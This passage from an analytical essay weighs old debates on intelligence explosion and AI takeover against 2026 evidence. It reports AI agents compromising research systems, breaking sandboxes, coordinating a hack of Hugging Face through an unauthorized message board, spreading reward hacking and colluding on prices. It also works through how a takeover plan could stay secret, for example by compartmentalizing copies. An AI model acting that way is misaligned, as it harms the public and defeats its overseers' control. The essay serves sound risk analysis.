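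He then described Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying it. In the 1960s Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made his team radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed a key idea. He thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

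Hanson accepted that AI might make the whole world economy grow much faster, as farming and industry had done. He expected many people to share in that growth, because rivals can copy or buy improvements. Edinburgh, for example, gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution but didn't take over the world.

Yudkowsky answered that self-improving AI would add a feedback loop that earlier technologies lacked, because the research would produce better researchers. Computer chips had been doubling in power about every 18 months while their designers' brains stayed the same. He asked what would have happened if those designers had been running on the newest chips. Hanson replied that economies are full of such loops. For example, better transport allows a more specialized economy, which then builds better transport. Growth usually stays steady anyway, because people make the easiest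 gains first.

Yudkowsky expected a single winner because AI programs of the time had such different designs that they could not use each other's concepts, so an improvement to one would do little for the others. Hanson thought commercial developers would settle on common standards. He also thought an AI would have to inherit a lot of human knowledge, and he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design.

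Yudkowsky and Hanson also argued about how fast the takeoff had to be. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of their debate, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of a fast takeoff as one lasting weeks or hours. Near the end of the debate, he wrote that a two-year takeoff would support his argument just as well. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after the first year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for two years, though with difficulty.

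### How far ahead the leaders are

In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson's account of the same idea, in which one AI and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. Nothing like this has happened so far. The leading developers employ thousands of people and need data centers that cost many billions of dollars.

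New ideas have also spread quickly between developers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and rival companies built their own models on it. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the training method and the model's full reasoning secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good as o1 at mathematics and programming, and published its parameters. According to Stanford's AI Index, the gap between the best and tenth-best models in a popular user ranking shrank from 11.9% to 5.4% in the year to early 2025, when the top two were 0.7% apart.

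Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of whether one AI could pull far ahead, because it was unusually far above the trend in hacking ability. GPT-5.5, released the same month, was above the trend by less. AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. By September OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, which later broke into a much harder network than any that Mythos Preview was known to have beaten. So a rival took less than half a year to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI also separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography, and announced them together.

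Open-weight models are a little further behind. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on an index of general ability. In mid-2026 AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking. The four-month figure comes from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, which require a long series of steps and on which GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

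Transferring abilities between different AIs has proved easier than Yudkowsky expected. Developers can't usefully copy a few parameters from one company's model into another's, but they can train one model on another's answers because language models all produce text. The models' designs are also much more alike than AI designs were in 2008. Hanson was right about common standards but wrong about raw data, because developers do get broad abilities by feeding huge amounts of text into a fairly simple design. However, that text contains much of the human knowledge he said an AI would need.

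Hanson's claim that no single project would outgrow the rest of the world has been *upheld so far*. However, the evidence comes from language models, and a different kind of AI might not spread in the same way. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a future type of AI will go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. If so, one group could reach superintelligence before anyone else thought of copying its work, even without recursive self-improvement. Language models needed far more work than that, so the prediction depends on an unusual discovery that nobody has made yet.

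### What more research buys

Kruel's objection would apply even if a project kept all its gains. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he argued that self-improvement might be possible in principle but require too many resources to be practical. He compared it to an antimatter bomb, which physics allows, but making the half gram of antimatter needed to match the Hiroshima bomb would take two billion years. He also quoted the AI researcher Shane Legg, who said that even the best possible algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from more computing power.

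Kruel's claim that each gain takes more resources than the last is *upheld so far*, at least for reductions in a language model's prediction error. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that this error falls very slowly as developers use more computing power. By their formula, reducing the error by a tenth takes about eight times the computing power, and each further tenth takes eight times as much again.

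But self-improvement can speed up even if each gain takes more research than the last, as long as the AI's ability to do research grows faster than the amount needed. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If they make their software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is more than 1, and more time if r is less than 1. In the simplest model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

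The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that nothing else slows the research. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 months | 57 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

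A small change in r makes a big difference to these times. The starting speed matters too, since they would all be a twelfth as long if the first doubling took a month instead of a year.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image-recognition programs, though the second figure had wide uncertainty. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought full automation would probably fit more than three years of progress into one year, but gave only about a 20% chance of more than ten years. These estimates rely mostly on the record of human researchers and on informed guesses, so they can't rule out either an explosion or a slowdown.

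### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad developed Kruel's doubt much further in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), which argues against the claim that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only how fast its intelligence would grow after that.

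Ordinary exponential growth is too slow for the most dramatic scenarios of AI improvement. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim of such rapid growth needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. In 1960 three researchers fitted a similar curve to the world's population. The curve reached infinity in 2026, but the actual population this year is a little over eight billion.

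Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty new American drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He argues that using AI researchers would not solve this, because the problem itself is hard, whoever works on it. He adds that improvement can stall at a bottleneck, the limit that Amdahl's formula describes.

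One of Thorstad's main examples is weaker than it looks. Between 1971 and 2014, chips kept doubling in power about every two years, but only because research effort rose eighteenfold. He cites this as a clear case of falling productivity. But effort doubled only a little over four times while chip power doubled about 21 times, which makes r roughly 5, far above 1. The example shows that ideas can get much harder to find without ruling out acceleration. It doesn't show that AI would improve explosively, because people did this research, and a chip with twice the power doesn't do twice the research.

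His bottleneck argument is harder to answer, because r doesn't account for steps that an AI can't speed up. He also allows that diminishing returns might not seriously hinder research only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An AI could be dangerous well before it was a thousand times as intelligent as a person, so Thorstad could be right about the singularity without ruling out a takeover. The futurist Ramez Naam similarly argued in 2014 that doubling an AI's intelligence might be much more than twice as hard, and he was still sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026).

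### AI that works on AI

Developers can now measure how much AI contributes to its own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks given to them without help, up from 23% in March. Task length here means the time a person would need. The paper also reports large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

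Agents still need help with longer work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in the research department. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI, which wants to automate this work, also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. This is much the same as Thorstad's argument.

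Much of an agent's work may have little value, so its workday is not a measure of progress. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, tried to estimate the effect on the models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the result. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

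The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, but 1.4 times as fast when models from all developers were included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so that other developers wouldn't see confidential information. Anthropic evidently agrees with Hanson that information leaks help rivals catch up.

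METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR doubted one of the company's own judgments, and thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that public models' research abilities are also improving, and are getting harder to measure.

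So far, AI progress looks more like the gradual takeoff that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected than the explosion Yudkowsky expected. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's main argument, that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that programmers should not be able to push an AI smoothly past the level of a very smart human without setting off an explosion. Steady work has since improved models a great deal. This evidence doesn't rule out a later explosion, and the doubled pace is evidence against the view that AI would contribute nothing to its own improvement.

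### Whether chips limit the gain

A doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1, because Anthropic's people and chips also contributed to its progress, and a single increase in speed could level off. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Others expect a shortage of computing power to slow it down.

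AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research computing on experiments and other development work rather than on final training runs for released models. If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each could run only a hundredth as many experiments. They could partly make up for this by choosing better experiments, testing ideas on smaller models and finding mistakes before a run begins. But some improvements only work, or only fail, at large scale.

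In August 2026, new security rules at OpenAI restricted work on Astra, and the computing power used for Astra-class training runs fell by 59.2% in a week. By OpenAI's count, work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, which shows how much its researchers value chips. The company calls computing power a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

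In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether researchers' work can substitute for chips, using ten years of data from four AI companies. Two reasonable models gave opposite answers. In one, extra research work could replace computing power fairly easily. In the other, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, it could hardly do so at all. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. That makes an immediate limit less likely, but nobody has yet tried a hundred times as much AI labor on the same chips, so whether self-improvement would become explosive is untested.

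### Five years, and the chance to learn

Some experts Kruel interviewed were even more doubtful than he was. He asked the computer scientist Michael Littman how likely it was that a human-level AI, running at human speed with a fast internet connection, would lead to superhuman intelligence within five years. Littman put it at 1%, and remarked that five years would at least allow some experimentation. One reader found the figure surprisingly low for an AI with access to its own design. Another thought an AI might well need five years, because it could find the best values for many of its settings only by trial and error.

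It isn't clear when Littman's five years would begin, because AI has not reached human level in everything at once. The change was very quick in mathematics. AI systems first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025, and sixteen months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Proofs are unusually easy to check, and a person guided that work, so other abilities may take longer. Littman's 1% estimate is untested for intelligence in general, but it now looks far too low for an individual field.

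Kruel also thought that if AI developed slowly, people could learn from small mistakes. Developers have done some of this. On July 20, 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Anthropic greatly reduced its models' sandbox-breaking within five months. This part of Kruel's argument is *upheld so far*, but faster progress leaves less time to find and fix each mistake before a more capable model arrives. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

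### When a few months are enough

Faster progress would also make a short lead matter more. If AI made research twenty times as fast as it was in 2024, a six-month lead would equal ten years of progress at the 2024 pace. A leader could also stop releasing its best models, so that rivals couldn't train on their answers. Hanson's objection therefore depends partly on Kruel's, because rivals months behind are a reliable check on the leader only if progress stays reasonably slow.

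Even if no developer ever pulls ahead, competition between AIs might not protect people. In 2008 Yudkowsky considered a world in which many AIs traded improvements and grew more capable together. Human brains could not adopt those improvements, so people would be left behind, like a country that the new technology never reached. If the gap between developers is small, several of them will reach any dangerous level of ability at nearly the same time, and open-weight models will follow a few months later. No single AI could then easily overpower the others, but an AI that wanted to take over would have more potential allies.

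## Whether a long plan with many parts could avoid a fatal mistake

More allies would also give a plan more parts and more ways to fail. In the 2012 thread, asr imagined a rogue AI that followed Nesov's suggestion and earned its money instead of breaking into computers. The AI builds up a large bank account, perhaps through insider trading, and hires people to buy equipment and build things. It gradually gains influence until it turns on the world. Asr found the story interesting but thought an AI able to do all this "without making any mistakes" was very far off. He wrote that the real world is messy and most interesting problems are too hard to solve exactly, so an AI would have to use rules of thumb and test whether they worked.

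Kruel doubted that an AI could keep track of a plan with so many parts. Viliam Bur had suggested that an AI might pose as a business to some people and as a secret society or a religious group to others. Kruel answered that controlling a global conspiracy would take "a computer the size of the moon". In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he also argued that an intelligence explosion needs five premises to be true, so its probability is the probability that all five are true. He called the case for it "strongly conjunctive", since each added condition can only lower that probability.

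### How errors add up

Suppose a plan has n steps, an AI gets each one right with probability p, and a single error makes the plan fail. If the errors are independent, the plan succeeds with probability p^n.

| Steps in the plan | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable | 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% | 37% |

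An AI that seems very reliable on any one step can therefore be likely to fail at a long plan. But small improvements in reliability matter more than they seem to, because cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets the AI complete a plan ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The table assumes that no errors are repaired. If the AI repairs a share c of its errors, each step has a (1 − p)(1 − c) chance of ruining the plan. At 99% reliability, an AI that repairs 90% of its errors has a 0.1% chance of ruin per step. It completes a 100-step plan 90% of the time instead of 37%, the same as an AI that is 99.9% reliable and repairs nothing.

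In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues tested error correction on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers asked a language model for one move at a time, collected several answers, and accepted a move only when it led the others by enough votes. The system got every move right, but the researchers had supplied the strategy, and every step had one correct answer.

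Voting works when errors are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same errors. A model's own errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, and had them keep a running total over many turns. The models got more steps wrong once the conversation contained their earlier mistakes. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering largely did.

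An AI also has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. A program that crashes produces an error message, but a suspicious supplier may say nothing and call the police. According to AISI, Mythos Preview finished a 32-step simulated break-in in 6 of 10 attempts. If every error had been fatal, that success rate would have required about 98.4% reliability per step, but the model could try things again without penalty.

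### Half-lives and time horizons

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR, like AISI, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's tasks mostly involve software. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. This horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI can keep working. An AI is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

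Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's early results. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has got, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If H is the 50% horizon and t the length of the task:

success = 2^(−t/H)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The task length for a success rate p is H × log₂(1/p), where H is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of H, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found a somewhat larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter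 than 50% horizons.

The best models have since become hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update for METR with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

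A takeover would surely require more than a week of work. The next table shows three curves for an assumed 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column is for a task of 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year.

| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of finishing 2,000 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 1 in 10^15 |
| Failure rate that falls during the task (a Weibull curve with shape 0.6) | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 1 in 1,400 |
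| METR's type of curve, with the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon | 10 hours | 24 minutes | 1 in 51 |

The third row uses the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which gives the horizon for a success rate p as H(1/p − 1)^(1/β), with the slope β set to 1. All three curves agree at 40 hours and are within about a factor of two at 80%, but they differ enormously on a year of work. Any argument from the time horizon that long plans are hopeless, or that they are nearly feasible, therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

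Ord has changed his mind about that choice. In February 2026 he accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, which fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents fail less often per minute as they get further into a task. The shape parameter was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A lower number means that success falls off more slowly on long tasks, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an AI would do better on very long ones. Ord called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

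Even the apparent fall in failure rates during a task may be a statistical illusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent fails at a steady rate on each kind. Among the long tasks, the agent finishes almost none of the hard ones, so nearly all its successes are easy tasks and its failure rate appears to have fallen. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't be used to distinguish this from real improvement during a task, but that repeated runs of the same task can help. If the failure rate were constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed would equal the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. In one release of METR's data, two runs by the same model both succeeded more often than that for each of the five leading models. This could mean that their failure rate rises during a task or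 that the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI, and Zhao's method can't be used to determine which.

METR's example supports the idea that some tasks are beyond a given model. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a long plan, retrying won't help with a step the model can't do, as it might with a random error, but such failures are easier to avoid if the AI knows its weaknesses and can choose a plan that doesn't include those steps.

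### Clean tests and messy work

The critics of time horizons mostly accept that AI has improved quickly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% when the human timings are treated differently. The horizons themselves are much less certain. A plausible systematic error in the timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

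The tasks are also cleaner than real work. METR wants them to be self-contained and mostly scores them automatically, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from METR's data for the best models in September 2026, with figures from inside two AI companies. Its ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes on real research tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap may come from impossible requests, since no agent can beat 80% at any length if a fifth of the requests can't be fulfilled. But other tests also suggest that agents struggle with real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

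Judgment seems to be a particular weakness of AI models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Someone planning a takeover would constantly have to make judgments, such as whom to trust and when to act, and might not learn for months whether they were right.

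Asr's claim that an AI could not carry out such a plan without mistakes is *upheld so far*, but it may not hold for long. Even with a constant failure rate, an AI would have a 50% chance of completing a year of work once its horizon reached 2,000 hours, 50 times the present figure. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, reaching that point would take about 20 months, and reaching a 99% chance would take about three and a half years. Nguyen and Fithian's results, and Naam's, are good reasons to expect progress to take longer on messy work, but the plan does not get longer as the models improve.

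### Multiplying the conditions

Kruel wrote his five premises as a product of conditions but didn't put numbers on them. Demski did, in his interview with Kruel. He listed what would make a human-level AI very likely to cause extinction:

- It is autonomous and has long-term goals (10%).
- It has not been socialized (10%).
- It works out how to use spare computing power on the internet (90%).
- It has a goal that is very bad for humans (50%).
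- It has no peers of similar ability (10%).

The product is 0.00045, which he rounded up to one in a thousand because other scenarios were possible. His first calculation contained an extra factor of 0.1. A reader spotted the error, and correcting it made the estimated risk ten times larger.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the conditions are independent, or if each number already takes the earlier conditions into account. For two conditions, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). With five independent conditions at 50% each, all five hold about 3% of the time. If a single cause makes them all hold or all fail, the figure is 50%. Even if the link is only partial, the figure can be much higher than 3%. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be very capable, and each condition has a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall,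 but all five now hold about 30% of the time.

Demski's conditions are linked. He wrote that an AI with many peers would be more likely to become socialized. If an AI without peers were certain not to be socialized, those two conditions together would have a probability of 10% instead of 1%, and the total would rise to 0.45%. His condition about autonomy has also largely come true, since companies sell agents to the public. Setting its probability to 100% as well would raise the total to 4.5%, a hundred times his original result.

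The revised figure isn't a better estimate of the risk of extinction. Rivals of similar ability now look more likely than Demski assumed, and developers put a great deal of effort into training models to behave acceptably, so other probabilities in his list should probably be lower. Even if the conditions are linked, their combined probability can't exceed that of the least likely one, which is 10% in his list. But his estimate gives little reassurance if two reasonable changes can move it a hundredfold.

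Three of Kruel's premises are linked even more closely: that rapid self-improvement is logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible. Anything economically feasible must also be logically and physically possible, so a reader who gave each premise 50% and multiplied them would count the same doubt three times. This error comes from estimating each premise separately. Kruel's formula avoids it by using the probability that all the premises are true together, which is correct however closely they are linked.

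A list of conditions also describes only one way for something to happen. If three independent routes each have a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 9%. People who expect a takeover can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the total chance, because the routes also share causes. For example, if AI proves bad at judging people, that would hurt both a plan based on recruitment and one based on running companies.

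Demski saw part of the problem at the time. He had listed factors that might reduce the risk and multiplied them until it became small, and he wondered whether he had found so many only because he was looking for them. Kruel's argument from many conditions is *weakened*, because it can't show by itself that the risk is small, and some of the conditions that once seemed doubtful have since been met. Someone telling a detailed takeover story should still expect most of its details to be wrong.

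### A computer smaller than the moon

Loup-vaillant's idea of an AI that gives each of its copies a job was also an answer to Kruel's moon-sized computer. He thought the copies would need no more bandwidth than a human organization does. The hardware is affordable. At the rental prices assumed earlier for a rogue AI, 50 copies of a large model can share a server that costs $24 an hour. A conspiracy of 100,000 copies would need 2,000 such servers, or 16,000 accelerators. The largest data centers have more than 100,000 accelerators.

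Getting the copies to work together is harder. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. No agent was in charge. Each claimed a task by writing a small text file, so that no other agent would take the same task. In nearly 2,000 sessions costing about $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel.

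The agents nearly failed on the kernel because it was one huge task instead of many small ones. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by letting an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part. He had also supplied extensive tests. The agents did an impressive amount of work by themselves, but a person had divided the project into pieces that the agents could check.

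Teams of AI agents fail in ways that teams of people also do. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in records of such teams at work. Roughly a third of the failures were between agents, for example when one ignored another's information or withheld information its partner needed. Others came from unclear instructions or poor checking of the result.

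Adding agents can make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same computing budget. A team with a coordinator did about 80% better than one agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

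A takeover would include some work that is easy to divide, such as searching for vulnerable computers, and some that is not, such as deciding what to do after a recruit is arrested. Cotra wondered whether the idea of a time horizon still makes sense for projects of several weeks, because people can divide a long project among colleagues but can hardly divide an hour of debugging. An AI that divided its plan well might never have to complete one enormous task, but it would need to complete many ordinary ones and keep them consistent.

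### Bad habits and shared plans

Demski thought that having many different AIs would protect people. He expected that by the time human-level systems were old enough to think about world domination, there would be many versions with different goals and experiences, "cooperating with humankind more than each other". Experiments have since tested whether AIs cooperate against others' interests.

Some of this cooperation needs no communication. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The firms settled on prices above the competitive level, apparently to avoid a price war, although nobody had told them to collude. By contrast, in a version of Vending-Bench with several shopkeepers, Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to do whatever it took to make money, and it wrote to its three rivals,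 who agreed to fix prices.

Bad behavior can also spread by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Cheating was almost as common when they saw the cheat rejected, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

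Thousands of agents can copy a cheat from one another without conspiring or having a common aim. Each still works on its own task for its own score, and would carry on in the same way if all the other cheating agents disappeared. In a conspiracy, agents do different things that make sense only together, and some do work that doesn't help with their own assignments. Copying could still make a conspiracy easier, because Demski's protection depends on the agents remaining different from one another.

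The clearest case of a shared plan came from real systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over several days. They coordinated on an unauthorized message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but together they pursued goals that none could have reached alone.

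Demski's expectation that AIs would cooperate more with people than with each other is *weakened*. So is Kruel's claim about the moon-sized computer, because at the same rental prices 700 copies would need 14 servers and cost about $340 an hour. Neither claim is contradicted outright. The hack lasted days rather than years, and the agents left enough evidence for outsiders to study their reasoning afterward. A conspiracy would have to communicate without leaving such a trail. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues tested whether models could hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Most did poorly, although GPT-4 was markedly better than earlier models.

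### Mistakes that a plan can survive

Asr's phrase "without making any mistakes" sets a stricter standard than people have had to meet to take power. A takeover has to avoid only the mistakes from which it can't recover. Adolf Hitler was imprisoned after his attempted coup in Munich failed in 1923, but he became chancellor ten years later. Fidel Castro's attack on the Moncada barracks in 1953 failed disastrously, and the government captured him, but it released him in an amnesty two years later and he took power in 1959.

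Even if an AI repairs most of its errors, its chance of avoiding a fatal one depends on what share of the remaining errors is fatal. Suppose an AI gets 1% of 1,000 steps wrong and repairs nine errors out of ten. If one in twenty of the remaining errors exposes the plan to people who can stop it, the plan has a 95% chance of avoiding exposure. If half of them do, that chance falls to 61%, even though the AI makes and repairs errors at the same rates.

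An AI could reduce the share of its mistakes that are fatal by choosing its steps carefully. It could practice a break-in on its own copy of the target's software, where failure has no consequences, and put off anything irreversible. It can't rehearse a conversation with a particular recruit in the same way, and a person who has reported a strange offer won't forget it. Some mistakes also close off later options. A company that discovers one bad copy of its model can retrain or delete the others it controls, which is a harsher response than Hitler or Castro faced.

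Running many copies makes the work more reliable but the plan harder to keep secret. If each copy has a 1% chance per year of giving the plan away, and the chances are independent, 100 copies have a 63% chance of exposing it within a year. An AI could limit the damage by telling each copy only what it needs to know, as spy agencies do with their agents, but copies that know less will coordinate less well and repair fewer errors.

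No one has tested whether an AI could keep fatal errors rare enough for long enough to carry out such a plan. Existing tests are too short or too forgiving. A model that fails on a cyber range or a programming task gets another attempt, and any opponent has learned nothing from the previous one.

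## Whether people would notice and stop it

A plan can survive many errors, but it will rarely survive discovery by the people who run the AI. Kruel thought they were bound to discover it. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* and the 2012 thread, he argued that an AI could not hide a plan for world domination from its makers, for four reasons:

- They can look inside it. We can only guess at another person's real intentions, but Kruel thought an artificial agent was not a black box in that way. "Lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection," he wrote.
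- They can predict it with its own methods. An AI that improves itself has to predict what the improved version will do, or it can't be sure that its values will survive the change. Kruel asked why people couldn't use the same algorithms to predict the AI.
- They will be watching. He found it very implausible that scientists, a company or the military would create an AI and let it run without bothering about its plans.
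- They can stop it. If an AI began hacking millions of computers, he wrote, people could notice and bomb it. Davis wanted every such machine to have an off switch that it could not reach.

### Behavior and intentions

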